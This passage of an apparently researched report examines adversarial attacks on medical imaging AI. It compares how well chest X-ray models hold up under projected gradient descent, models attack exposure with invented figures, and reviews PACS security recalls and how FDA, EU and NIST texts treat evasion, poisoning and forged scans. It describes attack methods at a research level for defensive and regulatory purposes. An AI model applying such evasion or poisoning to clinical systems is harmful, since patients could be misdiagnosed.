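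The choice of network can affect robustness to attack more than the type of image does. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, trained networks of five sizes on chest radiographs, skin photographs and OCT scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. The table compares the smallest, a plain five-layer network, with ResNet-50. The first number is accuracy on unaltered images, and the second is accuracy on images altered by projected gradient descent. The limit on the alteration, ε, is given on the study's own scale.

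| Type of image | Limit on the change (ε) | Five-layer network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiograph | 1 | 96.4% → 88.4% | 96.9% → 0.8% |
| Skin photograph | 0.1 | 96.4% → 92.6% | 95.2% → 43.6% |
| OCT scan | 2 | 96.3% → 78.4% | 95.2% → 36.1% |

Before the attack, the two networks were almost equally accurate on chest films. Afterwards, the smaller one was still right on most films, while the larger one was wrong on nearly all. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the ε that gave the largest gap for each type of image, so the table shows the benefit of a small network at its greatest. They recommend that buyers without expertise in adversarial defence choose the smallest model that performs adequately. But the tasks were simple enough for a five-layer network to reach 96%, and a product that reports 124 findings may need a larger one.

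The rows use different values of ε, so they allow only one rough comparison between image types. ResNet-50 kept more of its accuracy on OCT scans than on chest films, even though ε was twice as large for the OCT scans, so its chest version was probably more susceptible.

In two other studies, chest film models fell between the most and least affected. In the transfer tests by Finlayson and colleagues, the model for eye photographs lost the most accuracy and the model for skin photographs the least. When Bortsova and colleagues used one pretrained model to attack another with a different architecture, the AUROC fell by 0.70 on eye photographs, 0.28 on chest films and 0.12 on lymph node tissue. Chest radiography is far more common than retinal photography in most hospitals, yet its models were less affected in both studies. This evidence is limited, and neither study was designed to rank modalities,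 but the results don't support the idea that susceptibility rises with use.

#### Differences among chest X-ray models

Ghamizi and colleagues question whether chest radiography has a single level of susceptibility to attack. They reviewed 16 earlier studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers and found that each had used only one collection of films, and nine had tested only one network architecture. They then ran their own tests on three collections, seven models and 18 diseases, with 5,120 films from each collection.

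The study's main measure allows for films that show several diseases. For each film, it compares the k most probable true findings with the model's k highest-scoring findings and calculates how much the two lists overlap. This is ordinary accuracy on the top finding when k = 1, while k = 3 also gives the model credit if the right disease is among its top three.

The ranking of the models changed with almost everything the researchers varied:

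- With k = 1, the model trained on ChestX-ray14 held up best. It was right on 15.4% of altered films on average, about ten times the rate of the model trained on CheXpert.
- With k = 3, the best was a model trained on three collections together, at 35.6%.
- A ResNet resisted attack better than a DenseNet on films from PadChest, and the DenseNet did better on films from ChestX-ray14.
- Two other measures, based on the size of the error, favoured a model trained on a further collection, RSNA.

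Anyone who tests one model on one collection could therefore accurately report that chest X-ray AI is fairly robust or extremely fragile, depending on the model and collection. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that mixing collections makes models less robust, but their result for k = 3 suggests the opposite, so it is hard to generalise even within the study.

Ghamizi and colleagues also say that earlier claims of a 100% success rate are far from true. The comparison is not quite fair, because Finlayson and colleagues, who reported complete success on chest films, allowed changes about five times as large and tested only one disease. The attack by Ghamizi and colleagues may also have been too weak. When they allowed a larger change, the models' accuracy on the top finding rose from 3.8% to 8.1%, even though the attacker could still use any of the smaller changes. They suspect that 25 steps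 were too few to search the larger range properly. A better search would probably have lowered the models' accuracy under attack.

Confusing two unrelated diseases is usually more dangerous than confusing two similar ones, so another test aimed the attack at diseases that rarely occur together with the patient's real one. The model trained on all three collections, with k = 3, scored 11.1% under this attack, compared with 32.1% under the ordinary attack. A test that counts all errors equally may therefore not show how easily an attacker can cause a serious one.

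### What wide use gives the defender

The more common an examination is, the more likely a patient is to have had it before. Earlier films help to expose a substituted image, but they protect less well against a disease added to the patient's own film, since new diseases can appear between examinations. Software that clears normal films can benefit from this protection only if it looks at earlier films.

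Common examinations also attract more research. Antonissen and colleagues graded the published evidence on each European product, from technical tests up to effects on patients and costs. Chest products had the most evidence at the higher levels, which they attribute to the prevalence of chest disease, standardised datasets and well-established diagnostic tasks. Those studies measured performance on ordinary scans, so they provide little evidence about attacks. Hospitals can still use them to estimate the expected error rate, and a backdoor or poisoned update that harmed many patients would have to keep errors from rising above that rate to go unnoticed.

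Large public collections are as useful for adversarial training as they are for building surrogate models. In experiments by Rodriguez and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-8 correctly classified 82.1% of chest films altered with ε = 10, ten times the change that had defeated the ordinary ResNet-50. Its accuracy on unaltered films fell from 97.4% to 94.0%, a loss that would matter in a hospital. An attacker who designs the change around the defence might also succeed more often than these figures suggest.

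A large volume of films can also hide an attack. General practitioners in England requested about 1.9 million chest films directly in the year to March 2026. If software read all of these and disagreed with the human report as often as it did in LungIMPACT, there would be about 580,000 disagreements a year, too many to investigate each one as possible tampering.

### A worked example with invented figures

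A simple product helps to separate the effects of volume:

expected harmful errors = examinations × share attacked × success rate × share not caught.

The first two factors together give the number of attacks, which measures exposure. The third measures susceptibility. The fourth depends on the people and checks around the model. It must be measured only among successful attacks, because a crude alteration may be more likely both to succeed and to be noticed.

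Every input in the table is invented. The common modality has as many examinations as chest radiography in England, and the rare one has a hundredth as many.

| Case | Examinations | Attacks | Success rate | Share not caught | Harmful errors | Errors per million examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common modality | 8,000,000 | 80 | 30% | 25% | 6 | 0.75 |
| Rare modality, same share attacked | 80,000 | 0.8 | 30% | 25% | 0.06 | 0.75 |
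| Rare modality, same number of attacks | 80,000 | 80 | 30% | 25% | 6 | 75 |
| Common modality, better surrogate | 8,000,000 | 80 | 45% | 25% | 9 | 1.1 |
| Common modality, little human review | 8,000,000 | 80 | 30% | 75% | 18 | 2.3 |

In the first two rows, attackers alter one examination in 100,000. The more common modality has a hundred times as many harmful errors, but each patient runs the same risk. A health minister might care about the total, while a patient would care about the individual risk in the last column.

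The assumption of an equal share is doubtful, because attackers don't choose victims at random. Someone who wants to harm a particular politician attacks whatever scan the politician has. A dishonest clinic alters the scans that earn it the most money. If the number of attackers stays the same while the number of examinations grows, the share attacked falls. In the third row, the rare modality receives as many attacks as the common one, so each of its patients is a hundred times more likely to suffer a harmful error. Expensive scans that lead to expensive treatment could be in this position.

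Imaging volume affects the success rate only indirectly. High volume can raise the rate through public image collections and ready-made surrogates (the effect in the fourth row), or lower it if suppliers use the same data for defence. The breast ultrasound experiments suggest that a forger can do without large collections, so the difference between common and rare modalities may be smaller for forgeries than for adversarial examples.

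In this example, removing human review has a larger effect than improving the surrogate. Wide use also contributes to the removal of review, because the pressure to let software clear films comes from having too many to read. But a hospital or regulator chooses whether to remove it. England takes 8.0 million chest films a year and still requires a person to sign every report.

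## Recorded incidents and the attacks regulators ask manufacturers to address

As of November 2026, there appears to be no published, confirmed case of anyone maliciously altering a scan, a model or its training data to mislead clinical imaging AI, so the worked example used invented numbers of attacks. Criminals often attack hospitals, but mostly to steal data or demand a ransom.

### How much the missing cases prove

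Recent papers still rely on hypothetical cases. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a radiologist who finds a 12-millimetre nodule on a chest film. The patient has a biopsy, which finds nothing. Weeks later, a security review finds that an intruder put 47 synthetic images into the hospital's PACS and that the radiologist had read six of them. The paper states that this has not been shown to have happened. Pal and colleagues likewise write that an attacker could "theoretically" use their method to suppress a finding or cause a false alarm.

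Other papers are less careful. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) opens by claiming, without an example, that cyberattacks, including image manipulation and adversarial attacks, increasingly target radiological images.

The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because hospitals seldom check the integrity of images, and misdiagnoses caused by tampering can pass for ordinary errors. A hospital that discovered tampering also might not publish it.

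Suppose n attacks take place and each has an independent probability d of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If there had been 100 attacks, each with a 0.1% chance of becoming public (both figures are invented), the chance of hearing about none would be about 90%. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance for each, it would be under 0.01%. The lack of public reports is good evidence against frequent attacks that people sometimes recognise, but only weak evidence against a small number of well-hidden ones.

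The lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence against some attacks than others. A criminal who alters scans for ransom has to tell the hospital, so if this were common, somebody would probably have reported it by now, although some hospitals might pay quietly. A person who erases a tumour from an enemy's scan has every reason to keep it secret, so such attacks could more easily go unreported.

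### Ransomware, theft and infected equipment

*Healthcare in Europe* gives recent figures for healthcare as a whole. At least 289 cybersecurity incidents affected healthcare providers in the EU in 2024, more than in any other essential sector. Ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, caused an estimated 71% of the incidents that disrupted patient care. In the United States, the FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at healthcare organisations in 2025, again more than in any other critical sector. The EU and US figures come from different reporting systems, so they cannot be used to judge which region has the bigger problem.

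Nobody seems to know how many of these attacks reached a radiology department. Po-Hao Chen of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) said that successful attacks on radiology departments have increased exponentially since 2000, but he acknowledged that no published data exist, so nobody can check the claim.

*The IoT Within Us*, a history of medical device hacking by the security company Black Duck, reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs found 181 malware infections in its medical devices between 2009 and June 2016. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected a Bayer Medrad power injector, a machine that injects contrast dye for scans, in a US hospital. WannaCry spread automatically to vulnerable computers around the world, so it was probably not targeting radiology specifically. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* reports that ransomware has frequently targeted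 imaging networks and that attackers have exploited flaws in PACS.

Attackers also target suppliers. In August 2026 Philips, which manufactures imaging equipment, said it had contained an attempt to compromise a server holding internal data. According to Philips' *Security Advisories* (2026), the incident did not affect customers' systems, and the investigation was ongoing.

These incidents make it more believable that attackers can get the write access needed to alter scans, as the research literature assumes, but they don't show that criminals want to change diagnoses. Ransomware has to overwrite files to encrypt them, so a criminal who encrypts an imaging archive has that access. Data theft is weaker evidence because the thief may only be able to read the files.

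### The IntelePACS recall

Yesil (2026) reported in November, in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued a Class 2 recall of IntelePACS, a PACS made by Intelerad Medical Systems. The FDA uses this class when a product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or when serious harm is unlikely. Hospitals can keep using the software, but Intelerad is telling them to restrict access while it develops patches.

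The flaw lets an attacker hijack an administrator's session. After a person logs in, a server normally gives their computer a temporary token so they don't have to enter a password for every action. Anyone who obtains the token can act as that person. Yesil does not explain how the attack on IntelePACS works or whether the attacker must already be on the hospital network.

An intruder could modify or delete the data in a study (one examination's images and accompanying text fields) and lock legitimate users out. Yesil warns of altered imaging files, but it isn't clear whether the flaw lets someone change pixels directly or only the text. Changing the text alone could keep a scan from the AI or attach it to the wrong patient. Deleting the original is also a step that *Jekyll* requires.

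The timing of a change to a scan would determine whom it misleads. If the PACS forwards each scan to the AI on arrival, someone who later alters the archived copy deceives the radiologist, while the AI's result still describes the original. The radiologist's reading and the AI's result would then disagree, but such disagreements are common even without tampering.

Yesil does not mention whether anyone had exploited the flaw. According to AuntMinnie's *Philips issues Vue PACS security advisory*, Philips had received no reports of exploitation or patient harm from the flaws in its own PACS, but hospitals can only report intrusions they have noticed.

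### Similar flaws in other imaging products

FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare* (2025) describes another flaw, this one in the Centricity PACS-IW and related viewing software. An intruder could find the login details that service staff use, enter the system and "potentially manipulate patient data". GE told customers they could keep using the product if they made sure their network was secure, and that they should add safeguards such as a VPN (an encrypted connection) outside the hospital. About three months later, it sent instructions for changing the passwords. The record lists only four units and does not mention anyone exploiting the flaw.

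In March 2026, FDA classified another Centricity recall as Class II, covering versions 7.0 to 7.0 SP2.0.1 of the Universal Viewer. *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the software could expose users' login details on the workstations where they read scans. The HIPAA Journal's *FDA Issues Recall Notice for GE HealthCare Centricity Universal Viewer* says that an intruder could manipulate data or interrupt the service. The same month, GE began recalling 24 Revolution Apex CT systems in the United States because of a fault in how a connected server authenticates users (Iversen, 2026, *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*). A weakness beside the scanner could be more serious than one in the archive, because a change made before the scan is archived might reach every later copy.

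Flaws in shared components can affect many manufacturers at once. On 30 June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on five flaws in DCMTK, a software toolkit for handling DICOM files. One scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Philips describes the toolkit as extensively used in medical imaging software. According to The HIPAA Journal (2026), a researcher named Agarwal found the flaws with ordinary subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT, then confirmed them by hand. Attackers can buy the same subscriptions, so manufacturers may have less time to fix such flaws before an attacker finds them.

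These recalls and advisories show that an ordinary software fault can give an attacker the access assumed in many laboratory studies. None of them is an incident, and none concerns the robustness of an AI model.

### Attacks named in the official texts

In the United States, FDA's main guidance on premarket cybersecurity applies to medical devices with or without AI. FDA issued the final version in September 2023 and has since revised it. The guidance recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model, a security risk assessment, system diagrams and security test results, including those from penetration tests. For devices that contain software and can connect to the internet, the law also requires a plan for handling newly discovered flaws and a software bill of materials, which lists every component. Hospitals should be able to use this list to see at once whether a product contains DCMTK.

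The guidance advises manufacturers to treat hospital networks as hostile and to assume that an attacker can alter data in transit. The device that Mirsky and colleagues connected beside a CT scanner intercepted data in this way. In the 2025 recall, GE instead advised hospitals to secure their networks, which is reasonable for an old product but leaves the work to them.

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more specific. Its cybersecurity section lists data poisoning, model evasion, model stealing, leaks of training data, and deliberate attempts to make a model biased or overfitted (too closely adapted to its training data). Manufacturers would explain their controls against these threats and include penetration tests and tests with malformed inputs. Malformed files can show whether the software crashes, but they reveal little about whether it will misread a properly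 formatted chest X-ray with a few altered pixels. The draft sets no minimum accuracy for models under attack.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, output or performance. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. They must describe their cybersecurity measures in the product's technical documentation. Medical AI counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale, as with most diagnostic imaging software.

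These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Products sold before then generally become subject to the duties only after a significant design change, so hospitals could use older models for years without any Article 15 assessment.

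The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025. The taxonomy, which is not binding, gives manufacturers and regulators common names for attacks, sorted by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and discusses the limits of known defences. It covers generative models in more depth than the other texts do, including attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads.

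The table compares what the four texts name. "Indirectly" means that a general duty to protect data or software would cover the attack.

| Attack | FDA cybersecurity guidance | FDA draft, January 2025 | AI Act, Article 15 | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input altered to make the model err | Indirectly | Named | Named | Named |
| Poisoned training data | Indirectly | Named | Named | Named |
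| Poisoned pretrained model | Indirectly | Indirectly | Named | Named |
| Copying the model | Indirectly | Named | Indirectly | Named |
| Instructions hidden in an image | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Named |
| Forged disease that also misleads people | Indirectly | Indirectly | Unclear | Not a separate attack |

None of the texts treats attacks made with image generators as a separate category. The diffusion attacks on breast ultrasound and chest radiographs still count as evasion, because the definition depends on the altered image's effect on the model, not on how the image was made. A manufacturer could therefore test only projected gradient descent and reasonably claim to have considered evasion. Pal and colleagues want evaluations to include generative attacks with clinical limits on the changes, transfer attacks, and attacks that query the model.

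These texts cover forged disease less well. An AI that reports a forged tumour has made no mistake, so the part of Article 15 on adversarial examples doesn't apply. The broader duty to resist interference might apply if the attacker exploited a weakness in the AI product itself. If the weakness was in the hospital's PACS, the AI manufacturer would have a good argument that someone else was responsible. FDA's general guidance is more helpful because it covers data integrity regardless of what the model does with the data, and it applies to a PACS sold as a medical device as well as to AI.

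The word "unauthorised" in Article 15 leaves another gap, because a clinic that alters its own scans to obtain payment may be an authorised user of the software.

*AI driven pre-regulatory validation of PD-L1 analysis in lung cancer* shows one way a manufacturer may handle these duties. The product reads microscope images for a protein that helps doctors choose lung cancer treatment. Its security assessment starts from published accounts of known attacks and covers poisoning, evasion, data breaches and model extraction. Under ISO 14971, the usual standard for medical devices, any security hazard that could harm a patient counts as a safety risk, and the manufacturer must reduce it as far as possible. The assessment also covers attacks that change the coordinates of the overlay that explains the result to the user, which are easy to overlook when a test measures only the model's answer.

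This process is sensible, but listing threats and controls does not test how easily the model can be fooled. Two manufacturers could submit similar documents for products that differ greatly in how easily they fail.

### Advice to radiology departments

The American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM published joint cybersecurity guidelines in 2025 for radiology staff and their IT administrators. Four of the authors presented their advice at SIIM's 2026 meeting. According to Healthcare in Europe, they want departments to combine physical, technical and administrative safeguards, monitor their systems continuously, keep their own and their suppliers' systems up to date, and train all staff whose work a breach would affect. Benoît Desjardins compared the three kinds of safeguard to the legs of a stool, which becomes unstable if any one is weak.

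The paper covers the whole path of an examination, from the doctor's order to the finished report. Reza Forghani, a neuroradiologist who oversees imaging informatics at a group with 57 US hospital campuses, warned about stolen passwords, USB drives and discs. He said staff should never load a disc's contents into the hospital's system without a rigorous check. A malware scan would not catch a forged medical image or a line of hidden text, because neither contains malicious code. The department would have to ask the clinic that made the image for its own copy and compare the two.

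Forghani also said that AI creates new risks, because it can add or remove features when it reconstructs an image and can distract the radiologist. SIIM's *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*, which announces a webinar on the recommendations, lists AI applications among the systems that put data integrity and patient safety at risk. The advice presented at the meeting was mostly about access, maintenance and staff, which a hospital can control, but a hospital usually can't retrain a supplier's model or inspect its training data.

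### Robustness tests or network security first

Gerhart and Iyangar want regulators to require adversarial robustness tests and to treat the results as seriously as accuracy. They acknowledge that they mostly simulated white-box attacks, the worst case, but argue that attacks are easier for outsiders because they transfer between models and because model designs are freely available. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) supports a more modest demand, which it attributes to a 2019 roadmap by Wiens and colleagues, that nobody deploy a clinical model without some adversarial evaluation. The model would not have to survive the strongest known attack.

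Mirsky prioritises protecting the network and verifying images, as do Levy and colleagues. *Clinical AI in Radiology* calls cybersecurity a core requirement and recommends strong authentication, encryption, regular vulnerability checks and an incident response plan. The incident record favours this view, because hospitals already suffer ransomware and theft, and the same safeguards would make it harder to alter scans. They would also help against forged tumours, whereas a more robust model would not.

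Making models more robust can reduce their accuracy, which is another argument for network security. The chest film model that Rodriguez and colleagues trained to resist attacks lost 3.4 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered films, which would mean about 3,400 more errors per 100,000 films. A hospital would have to prevent more than 3,400 successful attacks over the same number of films to reduce total errors, and there is no sign of attacks on that scale. The comparison is crude, since a deliberate error may do more harm than an accidental one and a radiologist would catch some of each.

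However, this is an argument against a particular defence, not against testing. Testing does not change the model, so it does not reduce accuracy, and the manufacturer is in the best position to do it. The results could also inform decisions other than retraining, such as whether a buyer chooses the less fragile of two equally accurate products or insists that a radiologist read every film.

Designing a meaningful test is harder. Ghamizi and colleagues got different rankings from different measures, and the defences that Levy and colleagues broke had done better in easier tests. A mandatory test with a fixed attack and a pass mark would encourage manufacturers to prepare for that attack. It would be more useful to require them to report what access the tester had, which attacks they tried, how visible the changes were and how often each attack worked. An independent tester could run the tests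 privately, as Bortsova and colleagues suggest, without publishing details that would help an attacker.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, recommends that developers test how a model handles malicious use, corrupted inputs and the failure of connected services. It also recommends that hospitals give each user and program only the access it needs, log their activity and prepare to recover from failures. The review treats these measures as part of managing clinical risk, not just as IT work. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* notes that published accounts of imaging security standards and of monitoring after deployment still vary, so a hospital following this advice will have to work out many of the details itself.

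The best first measure depends largely on who controls the scan. Better hospital security is the obvious first step against an outsider, but it doesn't stop a clinic or claimant from submitting a manipulated image of their own. The organisation receiving the image, such as an insurer, needs proof of its origin, and testing the robustness of the software that reads it would also be worthwhile. But US law excludes some software for processing bills and claims from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA might never review an insurer's model.
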